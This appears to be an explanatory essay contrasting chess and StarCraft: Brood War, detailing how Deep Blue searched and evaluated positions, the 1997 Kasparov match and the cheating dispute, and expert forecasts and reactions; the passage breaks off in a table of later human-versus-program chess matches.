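# Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory and StarCraft: Brood War as a later test of machine play against professionals

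## What kinds of game are chess and StarCraft: Brood War?

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. In 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu played the video game StarCraft: Brood War against four computer programs in Seoul and beat them all in a total of 27 minutes, according to BBC News' *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. The two games have very little in common, which matters when comparing the results.

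In chess the players take turns, and nothing on the board changes while one of them thinks. Both see every piece at all times, so chess has no hidden information, meaning facts about the state of a game that one player cannot see. Chess also involves no luck, since a legal capture always succeeds. A tournament player may spend several minutes on one move, and *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine, states that it played Kasparov under standard tournament time controls.

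None of this is true of Brood War. The American company Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft in March 1998 and the expansion Brood War, which gave each side new units, that December. Brood War is a real-time strategy (RTS) game, in which all players gather resources, build and fight at the same time instead of taking turns. In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues add that most orders take a while to complete and that chance decides whether some succeed. For example, a shot at a unit on higher ground may miss.

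### How a game runs

Each player starts with one main building and four workers, usually far apart on a map of plains, ramps and cliffs. The workers carry minerals back from nearby patches, eight at a time, according to the fan-written StarCraft Wiki. Nearly everything costs minerals, and the stronger units also cost vespene gas. To collect gas, a player must first build a structure on a geyser.

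A worker costs 50 minerals and earns that back in seven trips, so more workers are the best early investment, up to a point. *Mineral Line*, a page in the player-maintained encyclopaedia Liquipedia, puts the ideal at about 2.5 workers per patch. But workers fight poorly, so a player who buys nothing else will soon be rich and defenceless. Buying only soldiers is also risky, because the player will run out of money if the first attack fails. Much of the strategy of Brood War lies in deciding how to divide spending between the two. Workers are also an obvious target, since a player who loses them loses the income that would have replaced them.

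Before the game, each player picks one of three races. The Terrans are exiled humans with flexible, middling units. The Protoss, an advanced alien species, have few units, which are strong but expensive and slow to produce. The Zerg are an insect-like swarm whose units are cheap and individually weak, so they win by numbers. The races also construct buildings differently. A Terran worker must stay until the building is finished, a Protoss worker can leave after starting it, and a Zerg worker turns into the building. Both sides in chess start with the same sixteen pieces, whereas Terran and Zerg armies have no units in common. Ontañón and colleagues nevertheless judge the three races to be extremely well balanced.

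A player's buildings determine which units they can produce. A Protoss player needs a Gateway to train Zealots, which fight hand to hand, and then a Cybernetics Core to train Dragoons, which shoot. Units also need supply, a kind of housing that players must keep adding. Terrans build depots for it, the Protoss build pylons, and the Zerg breed flying creatures called Overlords. Ontañón and colleagues put the limit at 200 units. As the first mineral patches run low, players expand by setting up a second and third base on fresh ones. Armies fight over these bases, and a player who keeps the opponent from expanding will often win later by having more to spend.

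A game of Brood War ends when one player has no buildings left, though the loser usually concedes well before that. Several Terran buildings can fly, so a beaten Terran player who doesn't concede can hide one over a remote corner of the map and force the winner to find it. A typical game lasts about 25 minutes.

### Fog of war

Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, and the fog of war hides the rest. Blizzard (1998) explained in the printed manual that the overview map in the corner of the screen gains detail as a player explores. But once a scout leaves an area or dies, the player can no longer see what the enemy does there. Units on low ground also cannot see up onto high ground.

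So players have to scout and reason from what they see. Blizzard's online player guide, *General Strategy*, gives examples. If a scout finds a Protoss base with four Gateways, the main building, some pylons and nothing else, the owner is almost certainly about to attack with Zealots. If it finds one Gateway, a Cybernetics Core and a Robotics Facility, the player should expect a "Reaver drop", in which a flying transport sets down slow, heavily armed Reavers among the workers. The right defence against one attack is wrong against the other, so a player who hasn't scouted has to guess.

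Scouting, which has no counterpart in chess, slows a player's economy. A worker crossing the map is not mining, and in the first minutes one worker is a noticeable share of the economy. Zerg players can scout more easily by floating an Overlord over the enemy's town and leaving it there. This can work for quite a while against Protoss players, who must build a Dragoon or a Photon Cannon before they can hit the Overlord. It fails quickly against Terrans because their most basic soldier, the Marine, can shoot upwards.

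### Frames and actions per minute

Brood War advances in steps called frames, though it looks continuous on the screen. At "Fastest", the speed used in competitions, each frame lasts 42 milliseconds, so the game runs at 23.81 frames a second, according to StarCraft AI's *Frame Rate*, a page for programmers. About six frames pass in the quarter of a second a person might need to react to a surprise attack. More than 4,000 pass in three minutes, which is not an unusual time to think about a chess move.

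Because StarCraft: Brood War runs in real time, how quickly a player can give orders matters. Players measure this in actions per minute (APM). Sending one worker to a mineral patch takes two actions, a left-click to select the worker and a right-click on the minerals. A player can select at most twelve units at once, so moving sixty soldiers across the map takes at least five selections and five orders, and fighting with them takes more.

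Actions per minute (APM) is a rough measure of a player's speed and a poor measure of skill. Guinness World Records' *Most actions per minute in a videogame* gives about 20 APM for someone with a week's practice and about 180 for a professional, with peaks above 1,000 in battle. BBC News gives up to 600 for top players. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because some may be peaks and others averages. According to Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, there is no standard way of counting, and the result depends on which commands the counter includes. Players also click the same order several times, out of habit or to keep their hands warm, and a simple counter includes every click.

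### Build orders, micro and macro

The opening of a game follows a build order, the planned sequence of buildings and units. In one extreme Zerg build order, the player adds no workers to the first four, saves 200 minerals for a Spawning Pool (the building that allows Zerglings, the cheapest Zerg soldiers), and sends six Zerglings at the opponent within the first few minutes. An opponent who has spent everything on workers may have no soldiers to stop them, but one who survives with the help of a few Marines is far ahead, because the attacker has hardly any income.

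A player's long-term strategy seems to depend on more than the build order, although Ontañón and colleagues write that the build order completely determines it. Justesen and Risi (2017), in *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, consider later adaptation equally important. They give the convincing example that a player who learns the enemy is producing flying units should stop producing only troops that cannot attack them.

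For the rest of the game, players divide their work into micro and macro. Micro is the control of single units in a fight. The Terran Vulture, a fast hoverbike with a gun, would lose to a Zealot if it stood still next to one. A player with good micro fires, drives out of reach, turns, fires again, and may kill the Zealot without taking a scratch. Macro is the running of the economy and of production. If a Protoss player has 1,000 minerals unspent in the middle of a battle, ten Zealots that could have been in it do not exist. Ontañón and colleagues put the contrast neatly: good micro keeps units alive longer, while good macro usually means the larger army. (Researchers sometimes use "macromanagement" more broadly, for the whole of a player's higher-level strategy.)

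Controlling units and managing the base compete for the player's time. The main screen shows only a small part of the map, so a player steering Vultures at the front cannot watch the base, and a player who returns to the base to order more units leaves the Vultures unattended for a second or two. Professionals switch back and forth constantly, which accounts for much of their actions per minute.

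### The professionals

Professional Brood War players earn their living from team salaries, prize money or sponsorship, and the job can take ten or more hours of practice a day. They are much stronger than ordinary players. On iCCup, an online ladder that grades players from E (lowest) to Olympic (highest), Ontañón and colleagues found that professionals usually ranked between A− and A+ and average amateurs between C+ and B.

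Most of the best professionals have been South Korean, for reasons that are fairly well documented. In late 1997 a financial crisis hit the country and many people lost their jobs. Some of them opened PC bang ("PC rooms"), where customers rented a computer with a fast connection for less than a dollar an hour. Rea (2016), in *Crafting Stars*, puts their number at about 100 in 1997 and over 13,000 by 1999. StarCraft came out in 1998, and South Koreans, mainly the owners of PC bang, bought more than a million copies that year, a third of the game's sales worldwide. Customers then began coming just to watch others play, so the owners organised contests and later sponsored the best players. Cable channels broadcast matches regularly from 1999, "pro-gaming" became an official job category in 2000, and the league finals of 2004 drew an estimated 100,000 people.

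Accounts differ on how much of this the government brought about. The Korea Times (2026) traces the PC bang to the state's turn towards information technology after the crisis. Jin (2020), in *Historiography of Korean Esports*, calls that a misunderstanding and says that people who had left big companies opened the PC bang, while public investment in broadband only contributed to the boom. Rea's history fits Jin's account better, since the government had just closed most of its free internet centres and the PC bang took their place.

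Large companies such as Samsung and SK Telecom later paid for whole teams. Song Byung-gu came out of this system. He won the World Cyber Games, an international tournament, in 2007 (Lee, *AI still has long way to go*), ten years before he played the programs in Seoul. The team leagues had ended by the time of the Seoul match. In 2012 the professional teams dissolved or moved to the sequel, though Brood War tournaments with prize money continued.

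### Brood War is not StarCraft II

That sequel, StarCraft II, came out in July 2010, and press reports often confuse the two games. BBC News illustrated its article on Song's victory with artwork from StarCraft II, although he and his four opponents were playing Brood War. The games are easy to confuse because both have Terrans, Protoss and Zerg, minerals and gas, and fog of war. Justesen and Risi describe the core gameplay as the same, with 3D graphics and new units added in the sequel.

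But StarCraft II and Brood War are separate games with different controls. In StarCraft II, a player can select an entire army at once and set new workers to go straight to the minerals. In Brood War, a player can select only twelve units at a time and has to send each new worker to mine by hand, so quick hands are a bigger advantage. A program for one game cannot play the other. AlphaStar, the best-known StarCraft program, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, played StarCraft II and never Brood War.

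Blizzard's 2017 StarCraft: Remastered improved the graphics and left the gameplay mostly intact, according to the World Video Game Hall of Fame, so a match on Remastered is a Brood War match.

### Bots and the word "superhuman"

"Bot" here means a program written by outsiders that plays a full game without human help, not one of the computer opponents that come with Brood War. A bot reads the game state and gives orders through a library called the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI), rather than with a mouse and keyboard. It can give orders to any number of units at the same moment.

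Here, "superhuman" means able to beat the best human players reliably, under conditions both sides accept. A win over a good amateur or a single upset against a champion does not qualify. Chess programs on ordinary computers have met that standard for many years, and Šustr, Malý and Čertický (2018), in *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft*, credit programs for Go and poker with "super-human" skill as well.

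The clause about conditions is the hard one to apply to StarCraft, because a machine can give orders faster than any human without playing better. One of the bots that lost to Song gave 19,000 orders a minute. A bot might also beat a champion through speed alone, with decisions no better than the champion's. Scientific American reported that DeepMind limited AlphaStar's reflexes to the speed of experienced human players because of this concern.

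## How did Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997?

Deep Blue chose its moves by game-tree search. It worked through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers and so on, scored the position at the end of each line, and played the move with the best guaranteed score. The mathematician Claude Shannon outlined this method in 1949, and Hsu (1999), the engineer who designed Deep Blue's chips, wrote that chess programs still followed it fifty years later. The method suits chess because players take turns and no information is hidden.

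### Searching a tree of moves

Chess has far too many lines of play for a computer to follow them all to the end of the game, where it would need only three scores: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The computer has to stop early and estimate who is ahead using an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without searching further. Programmers usually measure this estimate in pawns, so +1 means that the computer is about a pawn ahead.

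Suppose the computer has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions like this:

| Computer's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +9 | +4 | −2 |
| C | +2 | 0 | +7 | 0 |

Move B could lead to +9, the highest score in the table, but the opponent chooses the reply and will choose the one that scores −2. Each move is therefore worth its lowest score, and the computer plays the move whose lowest score is highest: max(min(3, 1, 5), min(−2, 9, 4), min(2, 0, 7)) = max(1, −2, 0) = 1, which is A. Programmers call this rule minimax. In a deeper tree, the computer applies it at every level, taking the minimum on the opponent's moves and the maximum on its own.

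Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. The computer first scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. It then scores the first reply to B and gets −2. The opponent can now hold B to −2 or less, whatever the other two replies lead to, so the computer skips them. The first reply to C scores +2, so C could still beat A, but the second scores 0, which rules C out. The computer has scored six positions instead of nine and still plays A. The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the computer had examined B, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine.

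In a real game, alpha-beta pruning saves an enormous amount of computing. If each player has b choices at every turn (the branching factor) and the computer looks d half-moves, or plies, ahead, minimax has to score b^d positions. Alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2) if it looks at the best moves first, so the same machine can search about twice as deep. Hsu put Deep Blue's search at close to 40 billion positions per move, and plain minimax could have taken up to 40 billion times as long to reach the same depth. Even with pruning, each extra ply takes about six times as much computing, according to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995).

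Stopping at a fixed depth can also produce misleading scores. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a pawn, the evaluation function adds a pawn, although the opponent may take the queen on the next move. Programs therefore keep searching captures past the limit until one side has none left or does better by stopping. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this capture search was worth as much as four extra plies. It usually requires searching two to four times as many positions, compared with about a thousand times as many for four extra plies.

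### Thirty processors and 480 chess chips

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu designed Deep Blue at IBM and described it in a 2001 technical paper. The machine was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chess chips, sixteen to each processor, which Hsu had built for this one purpose. Each chip contained a kind of electronic chessboard, with a small circuit for every square, and could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position.

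The search ran in three layers. In a 12-ply search, one processor (the master) searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four plies deeper, which brought the number to about a million. The chips searched the last four plies and the captures beyond them. The processors handled less than one per cent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, which was useful because the team could rewrite their software at any time but could not change a finished chip.

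Deep Blue searched roughly 200 million positions a second in quiet positions, the speed most often given for it, and about 100 million in positions full of threats. During the 1997 match it averaged 126 million, counting only searches longer than a minute. Its chips could in theory have searched about a billion, but much of that capacity was wasted. Alpha-beta search needs the result for one move before it can rule out others, so it is hard to divide among hundreds of chips.

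In three minutes Deep Blue could search every line to an average depth of about 12.2 plies, or six moves by each side. A strong grandmaster can see further when one side keeps forcing the other's replies. The designers had learned this when their earlier machine, Deep Thought, lost a correspondence match to the chess master Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead. For Deep Blue they gave up about two plies of depth in the search of every line and used the time to search forcing lines more deeply.

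Deep Blue used a system of credits to decide which lines to search more deeply. When a move was much better than all the alternatives, or was the only legal way out of check, the side that had to play it received credit in steps of a quarter of a ply. Once a side's credit passed two, the search used the excess to go deeper, so a credit of 2.5 added one ply and a credit of 3.25 added two. It therefore took a series of forced replies to extend a line. The other side had to give up the same amount of credit, which kept the search from growing indefinitely. When the team tried two positions from the match on a smaller version of the machine, a nominal 12-ply search reached as deep as 40 plies in places.

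### Scoring positions and choosing openings

Deep Blue's evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square. Others combined several facts, such as the value of a rook on a file (a column of the board), which depended on whose pawns stood in its way, whether the enemy guarded the far end, and how close the file was to the centre. The safety of the king counted heavily while most of the pieces were on the board and for almost nothing in the endgame, so Deep Blue tended to favour trading pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's.

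The designers set most of these values by hand. Campbell recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that machine learning was then too primitive to help much. Using one training method, though, the team found that it had set the values for the pawns sheltering a king too low, and raised them before the 1997 match.

Deep Blue chose its first moves from an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and three colleagues had prepared by hand. For positions outside this book, it used an "extended book," a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. The extended book gave each move a bonus or a penalty based on how often grandmasters had played it, how strong those players were, how recently they had played it and how well it had turned out. The largest bonus was worth half a pawn.

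The designers give the example of a 10-point bonus for the move d4, which pushes the queen's pawn two squares. Deep Blue would still search as usual, but would play d4 unless it scored more than 10 points below the best alternative. If the search gave another move, e4, 30 points, Deep Blue would play d4 if it scored 22 but e4 if d4 scored only 18. The bonus could thus decide between moves with similar scores, but could not make the machine follow grandmasters into a bad position. If one move's bonus was far above the rest, Deep Blue could play it without searching at all. In game 2 of the 1997 match, it played nine moves from the opening book and the next eight straight from the extended book.

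### The defeat of 1996

An earlier Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and lost 4–2. It won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at tournament speed, and the match was tied after four games. Kasparov then won the last two. According to Hsu, Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses and played to exploit them, and the machine could not adapt. Something similar had happened in 1984, when David Levy, a strong master, beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 although the two were of comparable strength.

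The 1996 machine had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. Its evaluation function had around 6,400 features. For the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chips, which raised the speed to between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Hsu and colleagues had put the gain from doubling the speed at close to 100 rating points, at least at shallower depths. (A player 200 points stronger than the opponent should score about three points out of four.) The extra speed was probably less important than the changes to the evaluation function, which took up most of the team's time between the matches. The team barely touched the software that divided the search among the processors.

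Benjamin, who had beaten a small version of the 1996 machine 2–0, joined full-time that August. He and other grandmasters played against the machine to find its weaknesses, and the team then tried to name each weakness and add a feature for it. Hsu also made the value of every positional feature adjustable from software so that the team could respond if Kasparov found a new weakness during the match, and the team did change the values between games. By 1997 a version with only 24 chips was outscoring the project's own grandmasters by more than three to one, which Hsu took to mean that it was among the ten best players in the world.

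### The match

The rematch took place in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997, with a prize fund of $1.1 million, including $700,000 for the winner. Most experts expected Kasparov to win easily. The table is based on the game records in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

| Game | Date | White | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 45 |
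| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 45 |
| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | Draw | 48 |
| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 |
| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | Draw | 49 |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 19 |

Game 1 went as Kasparov had planned. Computers of the time tended to overvalue material (pieces and pawns), so he gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, got better squares for his pieces and won the endgame. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) write in their report *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that Deep Blue could still have drawn after the queens were traded.

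Kasparov tried a similar approach in game 2 and chose a closed position, in which chess programs usually played badly. This time Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces. At move 36 it could have won two pawns with its queen, as most programs of 1997 would have done, but that would have given Kasparov active pieces. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pawn and, a move later, put a bishop on e4, blocking the one pawn advance that could have freed Kasparov's position. He resigned eight moves later.

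By the next day, chess players on the internet had concluded that Kasparov need not have resigned. According to The Independent, he could have moved his queen to e3 and forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other king cannot escape. His assistants waited until he had drunk a glass of wine at lunch before telling him. He thought for five minutes and agreed. But in a book published twenty years later, Kasparov wrote that the position had been lost after all. A member of the TalkChess forum disagreed in the thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, maintaining that the queen move draws even though chess engines at first give White a large advantage.

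In game 3 Kasparov began with the rare 1.d3 to get Deep Blue out of its prepared openings. He obtained a promising position, but gave up a pawn and could not make progress. In game 4 he reached an endgame that many thought he should have won. The grandmaster John Nunn later published what looked like the winning move, but Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, checked it with Komodo, a much stronger modern chess program, and found a defence. Deep Blue's log from the game contains the same defence, so the machine would probably have held the draw.

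Kasparov missed a win in game 5. Deep Blue made a serious mistake at move 29 by offering to exchange queens, and fifteen moves later Kasparov moved a knight when a rook check would have won, as Silver (2015) found in *Komodo 8*. Deep Blue then avoided losing by letting Kasparov's pawn advance while its own pieces attacked his king. Neither side had found the winning line, and the log shows that Deep Blue had predicted a different knight move.

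The score was 2.5 each going into game 6, which lasted about an hour. On his seventh move, Kasparov pushed a pawn to h6 to drive away a knight, a known mistake in that opening. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn, leaving Kasparov's king stuck in the centre, and he resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Many years later, Kasparov said he had known about the sacrifice but didn't think a machine would give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. To his horror, he said, the sacrifice must already have been in Deep Blue's opening book. His explanation would fit how he had played all week, though it is also more flattering to him than a mix-up in move order.

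### The suspicion of human help

After game 3, Kasparov publicly suggested that people might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. He could not understand how a machine could find the bishop move in game 2 and then overlook a simple draw. Campbell was furious. According to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, IBM denied cheating, and the rules allowed its team to change the program between games. IBM refused to give Kasparov the printouts he asked for during the match, but later published the logs online.

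Schaeffer and Plaat thought the puzzle had an obvious answer. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, far more than its usual three. It first preferred the queen move that won pawns, but its score for that move dropped as it searched deeper, and the bishop move kept the advantage without giving Kasparov anything in return. Deep Blue could search deep enough to find all of this, but not quite deep enough to find the perpetual check, which Kasparov also missed.

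Kasparov was right that other programs of the day would not have played this way, but later engines do. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reports that three leading engines all chose the pawn exchange at move 36. The queen move was not bad either, provided that White followed it with the same bishop move. Deep Blue's logs are also consistent with the machine choosing its own moves. Kasparov was outraged by another pawn move, 11...h5 in game 5. The log shows that Deep Blue intended to castle until its search reached ten plies, when it switched to the pawn move.

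Some readers of Silver's article objected that IBM could have altered the logs before publishing them, and that only a demonstration on the original machine would have settled the matter. They were right, and IBM made its innocence harder to prove by holding the logs back and then retiring the machine. Benjamin replied that IBM was merely indifferent and should not have to prove a negative. A deep enough search finds the disputed moves without human help, so they are little evidence of cheating. A hidden grandmaster would also have had to allow the poor queen exchange in game 5.

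Kasparov may still have played better chess than Deep Blue overall. Schaeffer and Plaat thought so in 1997 and blamed him for failing to use his chances. Silver, using the chess engine Komodo, largely agreed but found few serious mistakes by Deep Blue. Kasparov's advantage was much smaller than it had been in 1996, and one bad opening was enough to cancel it.

### The conditions, and what critics said about them

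Computers had beaten grandmasters before, but usually in fast games. According to Hsu, the first such win came in 1977 in a game with five minutes a side, and a machine first beat a grandmaster at tournament speed 11 years later. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost to a PC program 1.5–4.5 in fast games but beat it 1.5–0.5 at a slower pace. In the Deep Blue match each player had two hours for the first 40 moves, so fast play does not explain Kasparov's loss.

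A six-game match was also harder to dismiss than a single win. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov once in 1996, but he used the rest of that match to work out how to beat it. In 1997 Kasparov was the reigning champion, and his rating was at a record high. The match was also public. Up to 500 people watched each game on screens in the building, and IBM showed the moves live on the web. Anyone could check them, which is how the missed draw came to light within a day. The Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue team after 1997 Deep Blue vs. Kasparov re-match* credits Deep Blue with the first victory over a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament time controls. These conditions set a standard for later contests between machines and professionals.

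The match showed that a machine could beat the world champion, but six games were too few to show that it would do so reliably, which "superhuman" requires. If two exactly equal players drew half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did, each would win about 39 per cent of six-game matches, and only 23 per cent would end level. Hsu calculated that Deep Blue had performed at a rating of about 2875, against roughly 2815 for Kasparov, but warned against taking the figure seriously.

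Kasparov's lack of preparation is a stronger objection. Grandmasters study their opponents' games, but the 1997 machine had played none in public. He had the six games from 1996, but those were played by a weaker machine with a different evaluation function. Hsu and colleagues had estimated in 1995 that studying the games of Deep Thought, which Kasparov beat 2–0 in 1989, might have given him a 200-point rating advantage. That is only a guess, but it is more than three times the 60-point gap in Hsu's calculation. IBM's grandmasters could study everything Kasparov had published, but this seems to have helped them less than one might expect, because none of the openings they had prepared specially for him came up.

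IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the match sponsor, so it was paying the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity but thought concern about this arrangement was fair. They noted that Kasparov had not minded the same arrangement in 1996, when he won. They added that IBM had paid for a match with the champion without first having to beat other leading grandmasters, some of whom might have been harder for the machine to beat. Kasparov wrote that he had accepted the conditions and that the loss was his own fault.

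Kasparov wanted another match of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser, all the money going to the winner, and the logs of ten earlier Deep Blue games to study. These terms would have answered most of the objections. IBM declined, and Campbell later explained that the company had achieved its goal and wanted to move on to other research. He had gone into the last game expecting a draw and, probably, a rematch.

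## What did the 1997 match lead people to expect, and how was StarCraft chosen?

Experts made forecasts about computer chess for forty years before Kasparov lost, and most were wrong. In the 1950s they expected a machine champion far too soon, and by the 1990s many expected one too late.

### Forecasts before the match

The best-known early forecast dates from November 1957, when Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Speaking also for his colleague Allen Newell, he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The address appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the extract in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon made three other predictions for the same ten years. A computer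 would prove an important new theorem, one would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements".

Simon and Newell had little evidence for their prediction. By their own account, one computer played a fair game of checkers and several others knew the rudiments of chess. Their confidence came from a theory that people solve hard problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the possibilities to consider. They thought any large, fast computer could use heuristics too. When the ten years ran out in 1967, the program Mac Hack VI had just become the first computer to win a game in a human tournament. A year later its rating was 1529, about average for an American tournament player and nearly 1,300 points below Kasparov's in 1997. The chess prediction took almost forty years to come true.

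In 1968 David Levy, the chess master who later beat Cray Blitz, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the strongest program of the day 3.5–1.5, but lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that no program that played only chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter labelled this a speculation, though people often repeat it as a firm prediction.

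Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, argued that Deep Blue had already refuted Hofstadter's prediction that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. Deep Blue produced extraordinarily good moves, but it could not say what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis, a computer scientist, still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering towards those positions. The 1997 result seems to count against this as well, but Deep Blue still could not step back from the game, and its team did so on its behalf.

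Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Scientific American that by the time IBM took on the project in 1989, his team thought a win over the champion was a few years away, while other researchers thought it would take decades. After Kasparov won in 1996, Drew McDermott, who taught artificial intelligence at Yale, told his students that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years. Before the rematch, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six, but he scored two and a half.

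### What people concluded from the result

The philosopher Tim van Gelder pointed out in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997) that people already lost to machines thousands of times a day, at arcade games and on pocket chess computers. Those defeats had drawn little attention, but Deep Blue's victory was front-page news, and commentators immediately disagreed about what it meant.

McDermott's view became known through an article that The New York Times printed three days after the last game, under the misleading headline "Yes, Computers Can Think". In his longer version, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he calls the newspaper's title more flamboyant and agrees with the sceptics that Deep Blue was "not actually intelligent". It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or chat about the game it had just won. McDermott took intelligence to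 mean coping creatively with a wide range of situations, and Deep Blue could cope only with chess.

He rejected the usual reason for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent, which was that it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. Any explanation of intelligence that isn't circular will have to refer to smaller steps that are not intelligent themselves. A single neuron is not intelligent either. So the fact that each of Deep Blue's steps was mindless cannot show that the whole was.

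To sceptics who could object that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, McDermott asked how they knew, since people are unaware of most of what goes on in their own minds. A grandmaster might compare the board with 10,000 positions learned over the years, he suggested, and be aware only that the right one "just occurs" to them. If a computer did the same thing, people would see it laboriously checking 10,000 positions and call it blind. He compared saying that Deep Blue does not really think about chess to saying that an aeroplane does not really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He judged Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, because it knew a great deal about one very small subject.

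The argument counters the claim that calculation can never amount to thinking. It gives no reason to believe that Deep Blue was thinking, and McDermott did not claim that it did. His objection, that the machine was too narrow, would apply equally to a program that could beat everyone at StarCraft and do nothing else.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, thought the field had lost something in achieving the victory. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review for the journal Science of a book about the 1996 match, he called the victory the result of 22 years of engineering and a major sporting event. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have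 if geneticists had spent their careers breeding fruit flies to race.

His complaint was a specific one. He thought that programmers had found it easier to add computing power than to work out how people manage with so little, and he listed three human abilities that chess programs lacked:

- People consider only a few promising moves and ignore the rest, which programmers call forward pruning. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and from about 1969 programmers let the computer examine everything.
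- People who have seen that a move is bad in one position will not consider it again in a similar one unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program could do this. By 1997, programs were rejecting the same moves millions of times.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and think about each separately before combining them.

To illustrate the last of these, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that a program relying on search would not be able to look far ahead.

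McCarthy later added a footnote saying he had somewhat exaggerated how crude Deep Blue was, because someone had told him it did some forward pruning deep in its search. He still wanted chess research to continue. He believed that champion-level play was possible with far less computing than Deep Blue used, and he proposed tournaments that severely limited computing power, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines. But he doubted that anyone would pay for chess as science. In the 1970s he had told an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, about a student's chess program that he thought would help with recognising patterns in general. The official agreed, but asked that the student not thank the agency in his dissertation.

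Forty years after his forecast, Simon disagreed with McCarthy about what had won the match. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited Deep Blue's chess knowledge. They estimated that, after pruning, the machine had four or five moves to consider at each ply, so doubling its speed would let it see only about half a ply further. That seemed too little to explain how much better it played than in 1996. They pointed instead to its opening book, its improved evaluation function and its ability to weight the same feature differently in different positions. This is broadly consistent with how the Deep Blue team had spent its time between the matches. Simon was hardly neutral, because he had argued since 1957 that knowledge and heuristics were the key to chess.

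Even so, he and Munakata accepted that the machine worked very differently from people. They estimated that a grandmaster searches no more than about 1,000 branches per move, compared with 18 billion positions for Deep Blue. Their main recommendation, which proved to be good advice for Go, was that programs should learn from published games and from their own analysis, because people could not keep adding new patterns by hand.

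Their co-author, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, had expected Kasparov to win easily and thought Kasparov had prepared badly. But he did not think it mattered much, because a machine would have won by 2007 anyway. He compared the match to a race between a horse and a train, and expected people to keep playing chess just as they had kept riding horses.

### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM retired Deep Blue, so nobody could find out whether it would have beaten Kasparov again. Other programs took its place, most running on computers anyone could buy. The computer scientist Monty Newborn, who had helped arrange the Kasparov matches, collected the main contests in *Beyond Deep Blue* (2011).

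| Year | Human | Program | Human wins | Program wins | Draws | Score (human–program) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2–4 |

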